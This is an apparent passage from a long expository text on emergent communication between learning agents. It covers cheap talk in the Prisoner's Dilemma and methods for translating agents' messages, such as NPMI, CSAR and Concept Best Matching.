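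Zollman's 2011 alternative has one sender and two receivers who must take different acts, with the state determining who does what. The sender can solve the problem by sending both receivers the same message, which identifies the state, and leaving each to work out its own act. Someone who sees only that message knows the state but not the act, because the two receivers respond to it differently. The sender can also solve the problem by sending the receivers different messages. On its own, each message then identifies an act but not the state, because it goes to a different receiver in each state.

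The same idea applies to symbol 7. Suppose A sometimes meets a partner who repays cooperation and sometimes one who exploits it. If both partners understand 7 as the assertion "I am about to cooperate", the one who repays cooperation should play C and the exploiter should play D. If 7 works on them as a directive to cooperate, both should play C. With only one kind of partner, the analyst can't tell whether 7 is an assertion or a directive.

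In Chen's model, each message has two parts. The sender sees two facts about the world and the receiver sees a third. In half of the situations the sender's facts determine the right act, and in the other half the receiver must combine the message with the fact it sees. The agents can learn a code in which one part of the message marks which half they are in, and so works as a sign for "directive" or "assertion", while the other part keeps the same content throughout. But only 8 of the 24 stable codes that always lead to the right act have separable parts. Of the simulated learners that reached one of the 24, about a third reached one of these 8. In the other 16 codes, some parts have no content of their own, because the same part goes with opposite facts depending on the other part of the message. A dictionary that translated each part separately would fail for these codes, even though the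 agents communicate perfectly.

### Why a message shouldn't matter in a single round

A forecast, promise or request is of use to the agents only if the receiver has some reason to heed it. A familiar argument holds that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the receiver has none:

1. Each player seeks only its own payoff.
2. They play one round, so neither can answer a defection later.
3. Messages are cheap talk, so they leave the payoff table as it was.
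4. D therefore pays more than C whatever the players have said, and both defect.
5. Messages then have no reason to vary with the sender's intentions, and the receiver has no reason to listen.

The last step needs more support. If everyone always defects, the moves don't vary, so messages can't predict them. But learning agents make errors and change their habits, so at any moment some of them may be about to play C, and their messages might distinguish them from agents about to defect.

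In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann explained why messages may not reveal what a player plans to do. A player can gain from its partner's cooperation whatever it plans to do itself. With the textbook payoffs, a player who is about to cooperate gets 3 instead of 0 if the partner cooperates, and a player who is about to defect gets 5 instead of 1. In either case, the player does best to send whichever message makes the partner more likely to cooperate, so it sends the same message whatever it plans to do.

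In Aumann's own example, the argument for defection doesn't apply. Two cooperators get 9 each, two defectors get 7 each, and when only one player defects, the defector gets 8 and the cooperator 0. Nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. Even so, a proposal to cooperate is no evidence that the proposer will cooperate. A cautious player who has already decided on D would also propose it, because they get 8 rather than 7 if the other plays C.

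This counts against translating the message as a forecast or a promise of cooperation, but not as a request for it. Every sender gains if its partner cooperates, so "please cooperate" would be sincere from all of them. The request would also be useless, because the receiver already knows that the sender gains from its cooperation.

Deducting points for sending a message does not solve the problem by itself. In the textbook game, a partner who plays C instead of D adds 3 points to the score of a player who is about to cooperate and 4 points to the score of one who is about to defect, so a defector would give up at least as many points as a cooperator to send a persuasive message.

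### Repetition and binding offers

Repetition removes the second premise, since B can now respond to a false message in later rounds. But repetition alone doesn't make messages credible. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger respond only to moves, so a player who intends to defect against them loses nothing extra by announcing C first. Announcing C gives the sender an added reason to cooperate only if the partner punishes a broken announcement more than a defection without one.

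The players may not need words to communicate. Harrington and Zhao's *Signaling and Tacit Collusion in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* studies players who are privately either patient or impatient and who signal through their moves. An opening C earns its sender 1 point less than D if the partner defects and 2 points less if the partner cooperates, so it is not cheap talk. In a repeated game, an analyst should therefore consider whether the players are communicating through their moves, with the symbols merely accompanying them.

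Binding channels remove the third premise. *Emergent Communication Through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) compared binding offers with cheap talk in a bargaining game. Two neural agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had a private value for each kind of item. They took turns, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they didn't agree within a limit of between 4 and 10 turns, both got nothing. Some pairs could see each other's proposals, which bound the proposer if the other accepted. Others exchanged only strings of arbitrary symbols, with their proposals hidden. Some pairs had both channels, and some had neither.

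Selfish agents made good use of the binding channel. With both channels open, they got an average of 87 per cent of the highest possible joint reward, compared with 77 per cent with no channel. With symbols alone they got 75 per cent, no better than with no channel. Most of their messages repeated one symbol whatever the items were, and the two agents took turns getting everything.

Cao and colleagues also trained "prosocial" agents on joint reward, which removes the first premise. These agents scored 99 per cent with symbols alone and 95 per cent with no channel. To find out what information the symbols carried, they trained a separate network to guess the private values from the messages and the item pool. It guessed the second agent's values correctly 81 per cent of the time but the first agent's only 26 per cent, where chance was 20 per cent. The second agent had become the speaker and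 the first the listener. For selfish pairs, the figures were 25 and 21 per cent.

The same network's 94 per cent accuracy in predicting the selfish agents' final proposals is not evidence that their messages had meaning. The network did just as well without the messages, because these agents asked for everything on every turn.

Cao and colleagues took their results as evidence that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. That is a broad conclusion to draw from agents with no memory of earlier games, and the researchers suspected that repetition would make cheap talk more credible. The prosocial result also doesn't carry over to the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, because the negotiators had private values to share, while Prisoner's Dilemma players with a joint reward have nothing comparable to tell each other.

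In another experiment relevant to the badge reading, Cao and colleagues trained one agent against a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial. A community's symbols improved on silence in only one setting, where the agents had no name tags. Cao and colleagues suspect that name tags let agents identify the prosocial partners directly and ignore the symbols. The successful community did not develop a common language, although its members all had the same partner. Correlations between different members' use of symbol pairs ranged from −0.23 to 0.27, so each member's symbols would need a separate translation.

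### An adviser with a bias

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) shows that selfishness alone does not make learned messages uninformative. In its model, a learning program observes a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a decision maker, who then chooses a number. The decision maker wants to match the true number, but the program gets the highest reward when the choice exceeds it by a fixed bias. The program uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each message in each situation, and the decision maker always responds optimally to the program's current strategy.

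In the main version of the model, any stable outcome with no bias achieved at least 98 per cent of the possible gain from communication. With a bias, no code was stable. In simulations, the program used one message for all numbers above some threshold. Below it, the messages identified the number almost exactly, but the code kept changing as the program tried to exaggerate. Both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium that standard theory allows. Even an accurate translation of one of these messages would soon be out of date.

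"Cooperation" still fails as a forecast in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player gains from the same response, C, whatever it intends to do. With a bias of 0.1, by contrast, a program that sees 0.2 does best if the decision maker chooses 0.3, and one that sees 0.8 does best if the decision maker chooses 0.9, so the program has a reason to send different messages. Whether messages can be informative depends on whether senders with different things to communicate gain from different replies, which can be true even when there is a conflict of interest.

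### The secret handshake in evolving populations

In an evolving population, all three premises can hold and cooperation can still appear for a time. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) considers games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning strategies that rare mutants cannot displace once almost everyone uses them. If a population uses a stable strategy with a lower payoff than another, mutants with a secret handshake can switch to the better strategy among themselves, and so they spread. The better strategy is also stable, so a translation of the handshake could stay correct. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, however, cooperation is not stable, and mutants who give the handshake and then defect eventually displace those who cooperate.

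Miller, Butts and Rode (2002), in *Communication and cooperation*, observed this in a simulation. Their agents were finite automata, simple programs with a few states. Each state either sent a token or made a final choice of C or D, and the partner's token determined the next state. The tokens had no meaning at the start. Two automata exchanged tokens until both had chosen, then received the textbook payoffs. After choosing, an automaton could send only a "decided" token, which did not reveal its choice. In the main version, each of 50 automata played every other one once per generation. Each automaton had four states and could use two ordinary tokens. Better scorers were more likely to leave copies, and half of the copies had a random change.

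Miller and colleagues expected no cooperation and were mostly right, but there were repeated outbreaks of it. About 3.5 times in every 1,000 generations, mutual cooperation rose above 10 per cent of games, and it stayed there for 4.5 generations on average. In a run of 50,000 generations, the median gap between outbreaks was about 155 generations and the longest was 1,537. With selection switched off, cooperation varied wildly without distinct outbreaks, so random change alone does not explain the outbreaks.

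The cycle begins with automata that defect without sending any ordinary token. Since they never use their other states, mutations can accumulate there without affecting behaviour. Occasionally, another mutation activates those states and produces an automaton that sends a token, cooperates if it gets one back, and defects if it doesn't. One such automaton does no better than its neighbours, but two can cooperate with each other. If each of 50 agents meets the other 49, these two each average (3 + 48)/49, or about 1.04, while the silent defectors get 1. Selection therefore favours them, and their advantage grows with their numbers.

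A single mutation can then turn one of their offspring into a mimic by changing its final C to D and leaving the rest of the handshake intact. A lone mimic among 49 cooperators scores 5 in every game, while the cooperators average about 2.94. The mimics take over. Silent defectors later replace them, because automata that talk have more states in which a mutation can do damage.

The credibility argument is right that defection has the higher payoff at every stage, but it doesn't follow that messages never carry information. While the cooperators are spreading, a token is a good predictor of C. Mimics can exploit the token because cooperators respond to it without knowing anything else about the sender. Miller and colleagues found that conversations stayed long and varied for some time after cooperation had collapsed. An analyst who pooled the records of the generations that communicated most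 would therefore mix cooperators with mimics, and might conclude that the tokens meant nothing.

Cooperation broke out more often when the automata had more tokens and more states. Across 480 runs, each extra token was associated with about 1.7 more outbreaks per 1,000 generations, and each extra state with about one more. Miller and colleagues suspect this is because longer handshakes are harder to copy without an error. Automata with two states never cooperated, since they would need three to send a token and then choose between C and D. *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation* (Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms, 2011) reports a similar result in a mathematical model of finite populations. The signals had no meaning in advance, and having more of them benefited cooperators, who could use them to anticipate behaviour and avoid defectors.

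Other changes to the set-up can make cooperation last longer or return more often. *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* extends Robson's idea to the repeated game, with handshakes that lower a player's payoff. Cooperation then occurs a positive fraction of the time, even as mutations become vanishingly rare. Alexander (2015), in *Cheap talk, reinforcement learning, and the emergence of cooperation*, found that cheap talk can lead uncooperative learners on a social network to cooperate if they give less weight to older experience.

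*Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates 2,500 players in the donation game, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means giving up some payoff to give the partner a larger one. Each player either sends a signal or stays silent, and has a fixed reply to a signal and a fixed reply to silence, which makes eight strategies. Players usually imitate more successful neighbours but occasionally switch to a random strategy. On three kinds of network where players had about four neighbours, cooperation was highest when players switched randomly in about one update in 1,000. When everyone could meet everyone, cooperation failed completely without random switching and rose only trivially with it.

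Song and colleagues call their signal "cooperative" by stipulation. At the start, when all eight strategies are equally common, a player who sends it is no more likely to cooperate than one who stays silent. One of the eight strategies is to send the signal, cooperate with partners who also send it, and defect against those who don't. When a player with this strategy meets a silent partner, it sends the "cooperative" signal and then defects. Its signal is false if translated as "I will cooperate", but true if translated as "I cooperate with those who signal".

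## How dictionaries are built from records of play

A researcher compiling a dictionary usually starts with a log that has one row per round, recording the message and facts about the round. The simplest method is to gloss each message with the fact that accompanies it most often. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, with agents that described photographs to each other. They glossed each message with whichever of 12 broad categories, such as animals, was most common in the photographs it described. The glosses scored 0.643 on F1, a measure with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of assignments that are correct with the share of true cases they catch. About two thirds of the messages had one category that covered more than half of their photographs, but only 23 per cent had one that covered more than 90 per cent.

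Counting works badly when one fact is much more common than the others. If an agent mostly cooperates, the dictionary would translate nearly every message as "cooperation". Most methods therefore compare the counts with those expected by chance.

### A log of 1,000 rounds

Suppose agent A has three messages and can play either move after any of them. Over 1,000 rounds, it plays C 600 times and D 400 times. The next paragraphs explain the score in the last two columns of the table.

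| Message | Rounds | A then plays C | A then plays D | NPMI with C | NPMI with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 400 | 380 | 20 | 0.47 | −0.53 |
| m2 | 300 | 150 | 150 | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| m3 | 300 | 70 | 230 | −0.36 | 0.44 |

A plays C in 60 per cent of all rounds, so if messages and moves were unrelated, it would play C in about 180 of the 300 rounds with m2. It plays C in 150 of them. C and D are therefore equally common with m2, but compared with chance, m2 is slightly associated with D.

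Mutual information summarizes the table in one number. Before seeing the message, an observer has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about A's move. This falls to 0.29 bits after m1 and 0.78 after m3, but rises to 1 bit after m2. The average, weighted by how often A sends each message, is 0.65 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.32 bits, which means the messages remove about a third of the uncertainty. This shows that messages and moves are related, but not which message goes with which move.

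A dictionary needs a score for each pair. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks proposed in 1990 for finding associated words, compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(m, x) = log₂ [ p(m, x) / (p(m) × p(x)) ]

Here p(m, x) is the share of rounds with both message m and fact x. For m1 and C this is 0.38. If the two were independent, it would be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The ratio of 0.38 to 0.24 is 1.58, and its logarithm, 0.66, is the pair's score. A pair scores zero if the message and fact are independent, and below zero if they occur together less often than they would by chance. Mutual information is the average of these scores over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs.

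PMI is biased towards rare events. The PMI of m3 with D is 0.94, well above that of m1 with C, even though D follows only 77 per cent of the m3s while C follows 95 per cent of the m1s. A message that A sent just once, before a defection, would score 1.32, the highest PMI any message can have with D in this log.

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which Gerlof Bouma introduced in 2009, divides PMI by −log₂ p(m, x). This divisor is large for rare pairs, so the one-off message's score drops to 0.13. For m1 and C, the divisor is 1.40 and NPMI is 0.47. NPMI ranges from −1, when two things never occur together, to 1, when they always do.

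The analyst then chooses a threshold. At 0.4, the dictionary has two entries, "m1: cooperation" and "m3: defection", and none for m2. At 0.45, only the entry for m1 remains, and at 0.5 the dictionary is empty. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 adds a third entry, "m2: defection", although A cooperates half of the time after m2.

NPMI is still unreliable when counts are very small. If a log contains only one round of some kind, and A sent a particular message only in that round, the message and that kind of round have an NPMI of 1. An analyst who tries many labels on a short log will find some perfect matches by chance, so it makes sense to also require a minimum number of joint occurrences.

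### The same log with another column

So far the analyst has considered only A's next move. Suppose the log also records partner B's move in the previous round. B had played C immediately before 500 of the 1,000 rounds, including every round in which A sent m1.

| Message | B had just played C | B had just played D | NPMI with B's C | NPMI with B's D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 400 | 0 | 0.76 | −1 |
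| m2 | 80 | 220 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| m3 | 20 | 280 | −0.52 | 0.49 |

The best-scoring gloss for m1 is now "you cooperated last time", at 0.76, up from 0.47. For m3 it is "you defected last time", at 0.49, up from 0.44. The messages carry 0.64 bits about B's last move, twice as much as about A's next one. An analyst who never added the column would have seen no sign of this in the first table and would have published "cooperation" and "defection" with respectable scores.

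The comparison between 0.76 and 0.47 is a little unfair to "cooperation", however. Even if A had played C after all 400 of the m1s, and still 600 times overall, the NPMI would have been only 0.56, because A would also have played C in 200 rounds without m1. NPMI penalizes a gloss each time the fact occurs without the message. That penalty makes sense if the message is supposed to be the agents' only word for the fact, but not if the analyst only wants to know what the message predicts.

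The higher score also doesn't show that m1 is uninformative about A's next move. In 500 rounds, B had cooperated in the round before. A sent m1 in 400 of these and cooperated in 380 of the 400. The two tables don't show what A did in the other 100. If A defected in all of them, it cooperated in 76 per cent of the 500 rounds but in 95 per cent of those with m1, so m1 would be informative even to someone who remembered B's last move. If A cooperated in all 100, it cooperated in 96 per cent of the 500 rounds, and m1 adds practically nothing. To tell these possibilities apart, the analyst has to count messages, previous moves and next moves jointly.

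### Whole messages and their parts

Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Your Language*, used NPMI to compile a dictionary for a game about position. The receiver sees a random sequence of 60 different numbers and must pick out a target from five candidates. The sender sees only a window of five neighbouring places in the sequence, with the target masked. It doesn't know where the window lies, so it generally has to describe the target by its neighbours, as in "the number after 15". Its message is three symbols from a set of 26, which allows more than 17,000 different messages. The researchers trained 16 pairs of agents, which learned to play with over 90 per cent accuracy.

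Lipinski and colleagues searched the log in two ways, because some messages might have a meaning only as a whole and others might combine meaningful parts. To find the meanings of whole messages, they counted how often each message occurred when the target was first, second, second to last or last in the sequence, and how often it occurred when a given number was at a given place relative to the target. In one pair's dictionary, [18, 18, 18] means that the target is last, and [12, 16, 14] means that 15 is immediately to the target's left.

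To find meaningful parts, they split the messages into single symbols and adjacent pairs of symbols, and noted where in the message each part stood. They first looked for parts associated with a particular number anywhere in the window. When a part passed the threshold, they set it aside and counted what was left of the message against the position of that number. For example, the agents used the pair 0, 2 at the end of a message for the number 18. In [7, 0, 2] this leaves the symbol 7, which occurred when the target was two places to the right of the number named. The whole message therefore means "two to the right of 18". (The printed excerpt from the dictionary gives the opposite direction for 7, apparently by mistake.)

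More than 90 per cent of the agent pairs had dedicated messages for the special positions at the ends of the sequence, but only a quarter had separable parts for positions, like the 7 in this example. Lipinski and colleagues let the method assign up to 15 numbers to the same part, in case the agents used it ambiguously, but the dictionaries worked best with one number per part. They chose this setting and the thresholds, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 for different kinds of entry, by testing the resulting dictionaries on the receiver. The receiver's accuracy varied widely between kinds of entry.

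The same procedure could run on a Prisoner's Dilemma log if messages had at least two symbols. One symbol might stand for B's last move and the other for A's next move. An analyst who tested only whole messages would need a separate entry for each of the four combinations, and might not have enough examples of each. The log would also have to include the situations that the symbols distinguish. If both agents cooperate in nearly every round, as Liu's did by the end of training, the moves vary too little for messages to correlate with them, and every NPMI involving C is close to zero or depends on a few exceptions.

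The analyst should also count how common each fact is in the log instead of assuming a figure. Lipinski and colleagues approximated some of these probabilities, and they acknowledge that some of their NPMI scores fell outside the range from −1 to 1. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the analyst should not assume that C and D are equally common. In the 1,000-round log, that assumption would raise the NPMI of m1 with C from 0.47 to 0.66, only because it understates how often A cooperates overall.

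### Count, select, ablate, repeat

An analyst who scores every pair separately can end up explaining the same thing several times. If "red square" always means a red square, then "red", "square" and "red square" will all correlate with the picture. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, address this with an algorithm called CSAR, which removes each association from the log once it has found it. Its aim is to list a language's morphemes, the smallest pieces of a message that have a meaning. Each record in the log consists of a message and a set of labels for what the message is about. The algorithm has four steps:

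1. Count: list every symbol or run of adjacent symbols as a possible form, and every label or set of labels as a possible meaning. Count how often each form and each meaning occur in the same record.
2. Select: calculate the mutual information of every pair, treating the form and the meaning as simply present or absent in a record. Add the pair with the highest value to the dictionary.
3. Ablate: delete that form and that meaning from the records where they occur together.
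4. Repeat: go back to the first step with what remains, until there are no forms or no meanings left.

For example, suppose there are three records: "s" with a square, "st" with a crossed square and "ct" with a crossed circle. If the algorithm pairs "t" with the cross, it deletes the letter and the cross from the last two records. This leaves "s" with a square twice and "c" with a circle once, so the other entries are easy to find. Deletions can create accidental correlations in what remains, so the algorithm never lets a pair's score rise from one repetition to the next.

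Nobody has a correct dictionary of an emergent language to check the results against, so Boldt and Mortensen tested CSAR on artificial languages generated from known pairs of forms and meanings. They added complications such as synonyms, ambiguous forms, meaningless filler symbols and shuffled word order. CSAR achieved an average F1 of 0.90 when nearly correct entries earned partial credit, and 0.79 when only exact matches counted. IBM Model 3, an older method for aligning words in translated texts, scored 0.73 and 0.38. Most of CSAR's errors were entries with one symbol or label too many or too few. It did worst with small logs, overlapping forms and languages whose messages did not divide neatly into parts.

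They also ran it on human language, where a reader can judge the entries directly. It learned from English words labelled with their components that "ed" at the end of a word marks the past tense. Given English sentences paired with German ones, it matched "Member States" with "Mitgliedstaaten", and "the" with both "der" and "die". Some of its least certain entries were wrong, such as one that matched a final "s" with "boy".

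### Several forms for one meaning

Boldt and Mortensen then applied CSAR to five emergent languages and measured synonymy, where several forms have the same meaning, and polysemy, where one form has several meanings. They measured synonymy as the uncertainty, in bits, about which form the sender will use for a given meaning, and polysemy as the uncertainty about which meaning a given form has. In a language for objects with four attributes, each with four possible values, synonymy was 1.52 bits and polysemy was 0.58 bits. These values are equivalent to having about 2.9 equally common forms for each meaning and about 1.5 equally common meanings for each form.

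Synonymy was higher in all five languages, although in one the gap was only 1.04 to 0.95. Boldt and Mortensen attribute this to training, because ambiguous messages cause mistakes that reduce the agents' reward, while having several words for the same thing does not reduce it. They caution that five languages are too few to establish a general pattern. Some of the synonyms may also be CSAR errors, because an entry with one extra symbol would count as another form for the same meaning.

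Agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma are similarly under no pressure to be economical, so it is more plausible that Liu's [10, 15] and [20, 33] were just two ways of producing the same move. However, CSAR's evidence comes from games in which agents describe objects.

Synonyms also create a problem for dictionaries based on an NPMI threshold. Suppose that in the 1,000-round log, A used ten interchangeable messages in place of m1, sending each 40 times and cooperating after 38 of those. Each would predict cooperation exactly as well as m1 did, but its NPMI with C would be only 0.14. With a threshold of 0.4, the dictionary would lose its entry for cooperation, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the agents had no word for it. CSAR has no threshold and continues until no material is left, so it could still list all ten, but it would also include weaker and less reliable pairs.

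### The labels CSAR starts with

CSAR finds which forms go with which labels, but the researcher has to supply the labels. Boldt and Mortensen say they assume that the meanings are "already broken down into individual components of interest". The algorithm can combine labels into sets, but it cannot discover a distinction that is missing from them.

One of their tests on human language shows what happens when the right label is missing. The researchers used English captions as the messages and lists of the objects in each photograph as the labels. CSAR matched "cat" with cat and "skier" with the set of person and skis. But it also matched "bathroom" with sink, "kitchen" with oven and "snow" with skis, because the lists had no labels for rooms or weather. An English speaker can see that "bathroom" doesn't mean sink, but if agents had invented the messages, that entry would have looked as good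 as the one for "cat".

To use CSAR on a Prisoner's Dilemma log, an analyst would have to label every round. The labels for each round could include A's next move, B's last move, whether it is the opening round, and whether B has ever defected. A's strategy would be harder to label, because the analyst would first have to work it out from A's behaviour or program.

The scoring formula would also need a small addition, because it measures how much the presence of a form reveals about the presence of a label, but not whether the form makes the label more or less likely. When there are only two moves, C is present exactly when D is absent, so m1 scores 0.29 bits with either label. None of the published tie-breaking rules separates the two. An analyst could exclude pairs that occur together less often than chance predicts, which would leave m1 with C.

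With that addition, "you cooperated last time" scores 0.61 bits for m1 in the 1,000-round log. CSAR also scores sets of labels, such as "you cooperated last time and I will cooperate now". The score of this longer gloss depends on what A did in the 100 rounds in which B had just cooperated but A did not send m1. If A defected in all of them, the longer gloss scores 0.84 bits and CSAR chooses it. If A cooperated in all of them, it scores only 0.49 bits and CSAR chooses the shorter one. In that case, CSAR deletes m1 from all 400 records that contain it, because B had cooperated before every one of them. "Cooperation" in the sense of A's next move can then no longer become an entry for m1, so the final dictionary would not show that A cooperated after 95 per cent of the m1s.

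### Forcing one word onto one concept

Concept Best Matching, by contrast, does not allow synonyms. In *Concept-Best-Matching*, Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024) count how often each of the agents' words occurs with each human concept. They then use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, to find the one-to-one pairing of words and concepts with the highest total count. Dividing this total by the number of words or concepts used, whichever is larger in each record, gives a score between 0 and 1.

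In the 1,000-round log, the best pairing for A's next move is m1 with C and m3 with D. This pairing fits 380 + 230 = 610 rounds, a score of 0.61. In another 300 rounds A sent m2, which is not paired with either move. Carmeli and colleagues call such a word a paraphrase, though in this log m2 is closer to a word with no clear meaning. In the other 90 rounds A sent m1 before D or m3 before C, which the method counts as ambiguity. The method would also report any concept that had no word.

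The one-to-one rule can produce odd entries when labels overlap. If the analyst supplies labels for both A's next move and B's last move, the best pairing is m1 with "you cooperated last time", m2 with "you defected last time" and m3 with "I will defect". But "you defected last time" fits m3 better than it fits m2, and it also fits m3 better than "I will defect" does. It is paired with m2 only because m2 has no good alternative, and this gives a total of 850 instead of 830.

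The score also needs a baseline. If A sent the same message in every round, the method would match it with C and the score would be 0.60, almost the same as for the three informative messages. If A cooperated 95 per cent of the time, a constant message would score 0.95. This is less of a problem in the games that Carmeli and colleagues studied, which had 17 or 50 concepts, so no single concept could account for most of the total. For a Prisoner's Dilemma, an analyst should at least report the score of a constant message next to the score of the actual messages.

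In those games, the agents had to identify objects by properties such as shape, colour and position. Scores in the main experiments ranged from 0.23 to 0.73. Pairs that were better at the game tended to score higher, but one pair that identified the right objects with 77 per cent accuracy scored only 0.23. The method requires correct labels for every record. Small samples inflate the scores, which stabilised only above about 500 records.

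In *CtD*, a later study by the same researchers (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026), agents first trained on groups of objects that shared exactly one concept, such as being blue, and stored what they learned in a codebook like the one Liu used. When they then had to describe objects with several properties, they scored a perfect 1.00 on two datasets, compared with 0.25 and 0.47 without the first stage. Because the first stage sorted the examples by the same concepts later used for scoring, the result shows that agents can learn a language with a one-to-one dictionary, but not that they tend to invent one.

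On a third dataset, which presented the same kind of information as QR codes, agents without the preliminary training were 98 per cent accurate but scored 0.17. They communicated almost perfectly in a language that no table matching single words to concepts could translate. Carmeli and colleagues found that the preliminary training did not raise the score on this dataset and slightly lowered the accuracy.

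### Translating without paired examples

All of these methods need a log that pairs each message with labels. Levy and colleagues trained a translation system without such pairs, using a collection of agents' messages about photographs and an unmatched collection of English captions. They started with a model of English and trained it on both collections. In the main exercise, called back-translation, the model translated a sentence into the other language and back, and learned to recover the original. It also learned to repair sentences with missing or shuffled words.

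The researchers compared the translations with captions that people had written for the same photographs. They used several measures, including BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. Average BLEU scores ranged from 6.08 to 9.21 out of 100, depending on the game the agents had played. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, so the translations depended on something the agents had learned. The scores are still low compared with ordinary machine translation, but the same system scored only 5.65 when translating Chinese captions, though it had fewer of those.

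The best translations captured the main subject but were unreliable on details. A photograph of a laptop and a second monitor became "a table with a laptop and a mouse", and a red and white bus became blue and white. Levy and colleagues attribute invented additions to the training captions, which were all of similar length, so the system tended to keep writing after it had conveyed the message's content. One message, a single symbol repeated, became "A man riding a skateboard down a street", which is probably more than the agents had encoded.

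In one version of the game, all the candidate photographs contained the same kind of object. If the target showed sheep, so did the others, so a message that meant only "sheep" would not have helped the receiver identify the target. Levy and his co-authors suspect that the agents relied on features such as camera angle, background and the size of objects. The system translated one of these messages as "A herd of sheep grazing on a lush green field", because that is how people caption such photographs. The translation may describe the photograph accurately but omit the information that helped the receiver choose.

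A Prisoner's Dilemma version would need a large collection of messages and a collection of English text about similar situations, perhaps the chat of people playing the same game. Three messages would be far too few, because the method relies on patterns in how symbols combine. The English text would also bias the translations. People who play the game write many proposals and promises to cooperate, so the system would tend to produce these even from messages that only reported the last move. The researcher would probably have to retrain the system for each pair of agents. Levy and colleagues compared separate training runs of the same game and found almost no relation between how well a photograph's message translated in one run and how well it translated in another, which suggests that each pair had developed a different code.

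## How the analyst's categories enter the dictionary

A dictionary of "cooperation" and "defection" could contain mistakes like CSAR's pairing of "bathroom" with sink, and nobody would notice them. The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. A method for compiling a dictionary can return only the labels that a person gave it.
2. The agents may divide situations in some other way.
3. A label that is too coarse, or that cuts across the agents' own division, can still fit the data well.
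4. A good fit therefore does not show that the agents draw the analyst's distinction.

The argument doesn't show that any particular gloss is wrong. It only limits what a high score can establish.

The first premise needs a small correction. A method that uses a threshold can leave a message without an entry, as the NPMI dictionary did for m2, and a missing entry suggests that the list of labels is incomplete. An analyst can then look through the log and think of a new label. But the new label is still one that a person has thought of, and the premise is hard to dispute when worded that way.

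### Where human categories come in

The analyst's categories can enter the dictionary through more than the list of labels. Some of the researcher's choices change only how the agents are described, while others change how they behave. If Liu had called the two moves "left" and "right", training would have produced exactly the same networks. The list of labels and the choice of examples to print also affect only the description. The payoffs, however, shape what the agents learn. A rule that decodes messages into moves, like Liu's K/2 rule, can also shape it, and so can a training loss that ties symbols to labels, as Liu's intent loss may have done.

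Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, openly used a loss of this kind. In their game, two agents see a pair of photographs. The sender knows which one is the target and sends a single symbol, and the receiver has to pick the target. In one experiment, the sender spent half of its training on a separate task, labelling photographs of 100 kinds of object with their usual English names. When the target in the game was one of these objects, the sender used the symbol for its English name 47 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance.

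Lazaridou and colleagues wanted a code that people could read, and they partly succeeded. When people were shown pairs of photographs with the sender's word, they picked the right photograph 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Few of the photographs showed anything the sender had learned to name, so it used related words for the rest. The match with English is misleading only if it is cited as evidence that the agents arrived at human categories unaided.

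The same survey shows how much the choice of examples matters. Lazaridou and colleagues discuss two cases in detail. The sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people chose correctly. It used "fence" for a patch of land, and eight of ten did. Anyone who judged the code from these two examples would think it much clearer than it was. A few entries picked at random would give a fairer picture.

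### "Cooperate" as the name of a row

In everyday English, "cooperate" suggests goodwill and a shared purpose, but in the payoff table it is the name of a row. The two uses can even conflict. A prisoner who confesses is cooperating with the police in the ordinary sense but defecting in the game. Two firms that both keep their prices high are cooperating in the game, but their customers would call it collusion.

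The computer scientist Drew McDermott named this sort of problem "wishful mnemonics" in a 1976 critique of artificial intelligence research. These are labels, such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", that programmers give to parts of their programs and that suggest abilities nobody has demonstrated. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's remedy of renaming the program's main loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* gives another of McDermott's examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. The program is much less impressive if "state of mind" is renamed "G1073", because it then contains only the statement that happiness is a G1073.

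To apply the test to a Prisoner's Dilemma dictionary, we can simply call the moves G1 and G2. "The agents came to prefer sequences that produce G1, because G1 earned a higher joint reward" keeps its full meaning. "Feigning G2 to ultimately play G1" is still a claim that the sender leads its partner to expect G2 and then plays G1. But it no longer sounds like familiar human behavior, and it is more obvious that the claim needs checking.

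Mitchell argues that such words can mislead the public and reporters, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems, even if researchers mean them as shorthand that everyone in the field understands. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) makes a related point about research on language software, where specialists read some terms as purely technical while outsiders connect them with thinking.

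Game theorists are more justified than most in using the word "cooperate", because they first define it by the payoffs. The word becomes misleading when it is taken from the payoff table and used as a dictionary entry. Readers expect a dictionary to use words in their ordinary sense, and they can't tell from the entry "m1: cooperation" that it means "row 1".

### Agents that sort things differently

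Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from games with pictures or objects. It built up over a few years, as researchers looked more closely at codes that had seemed readable at first.

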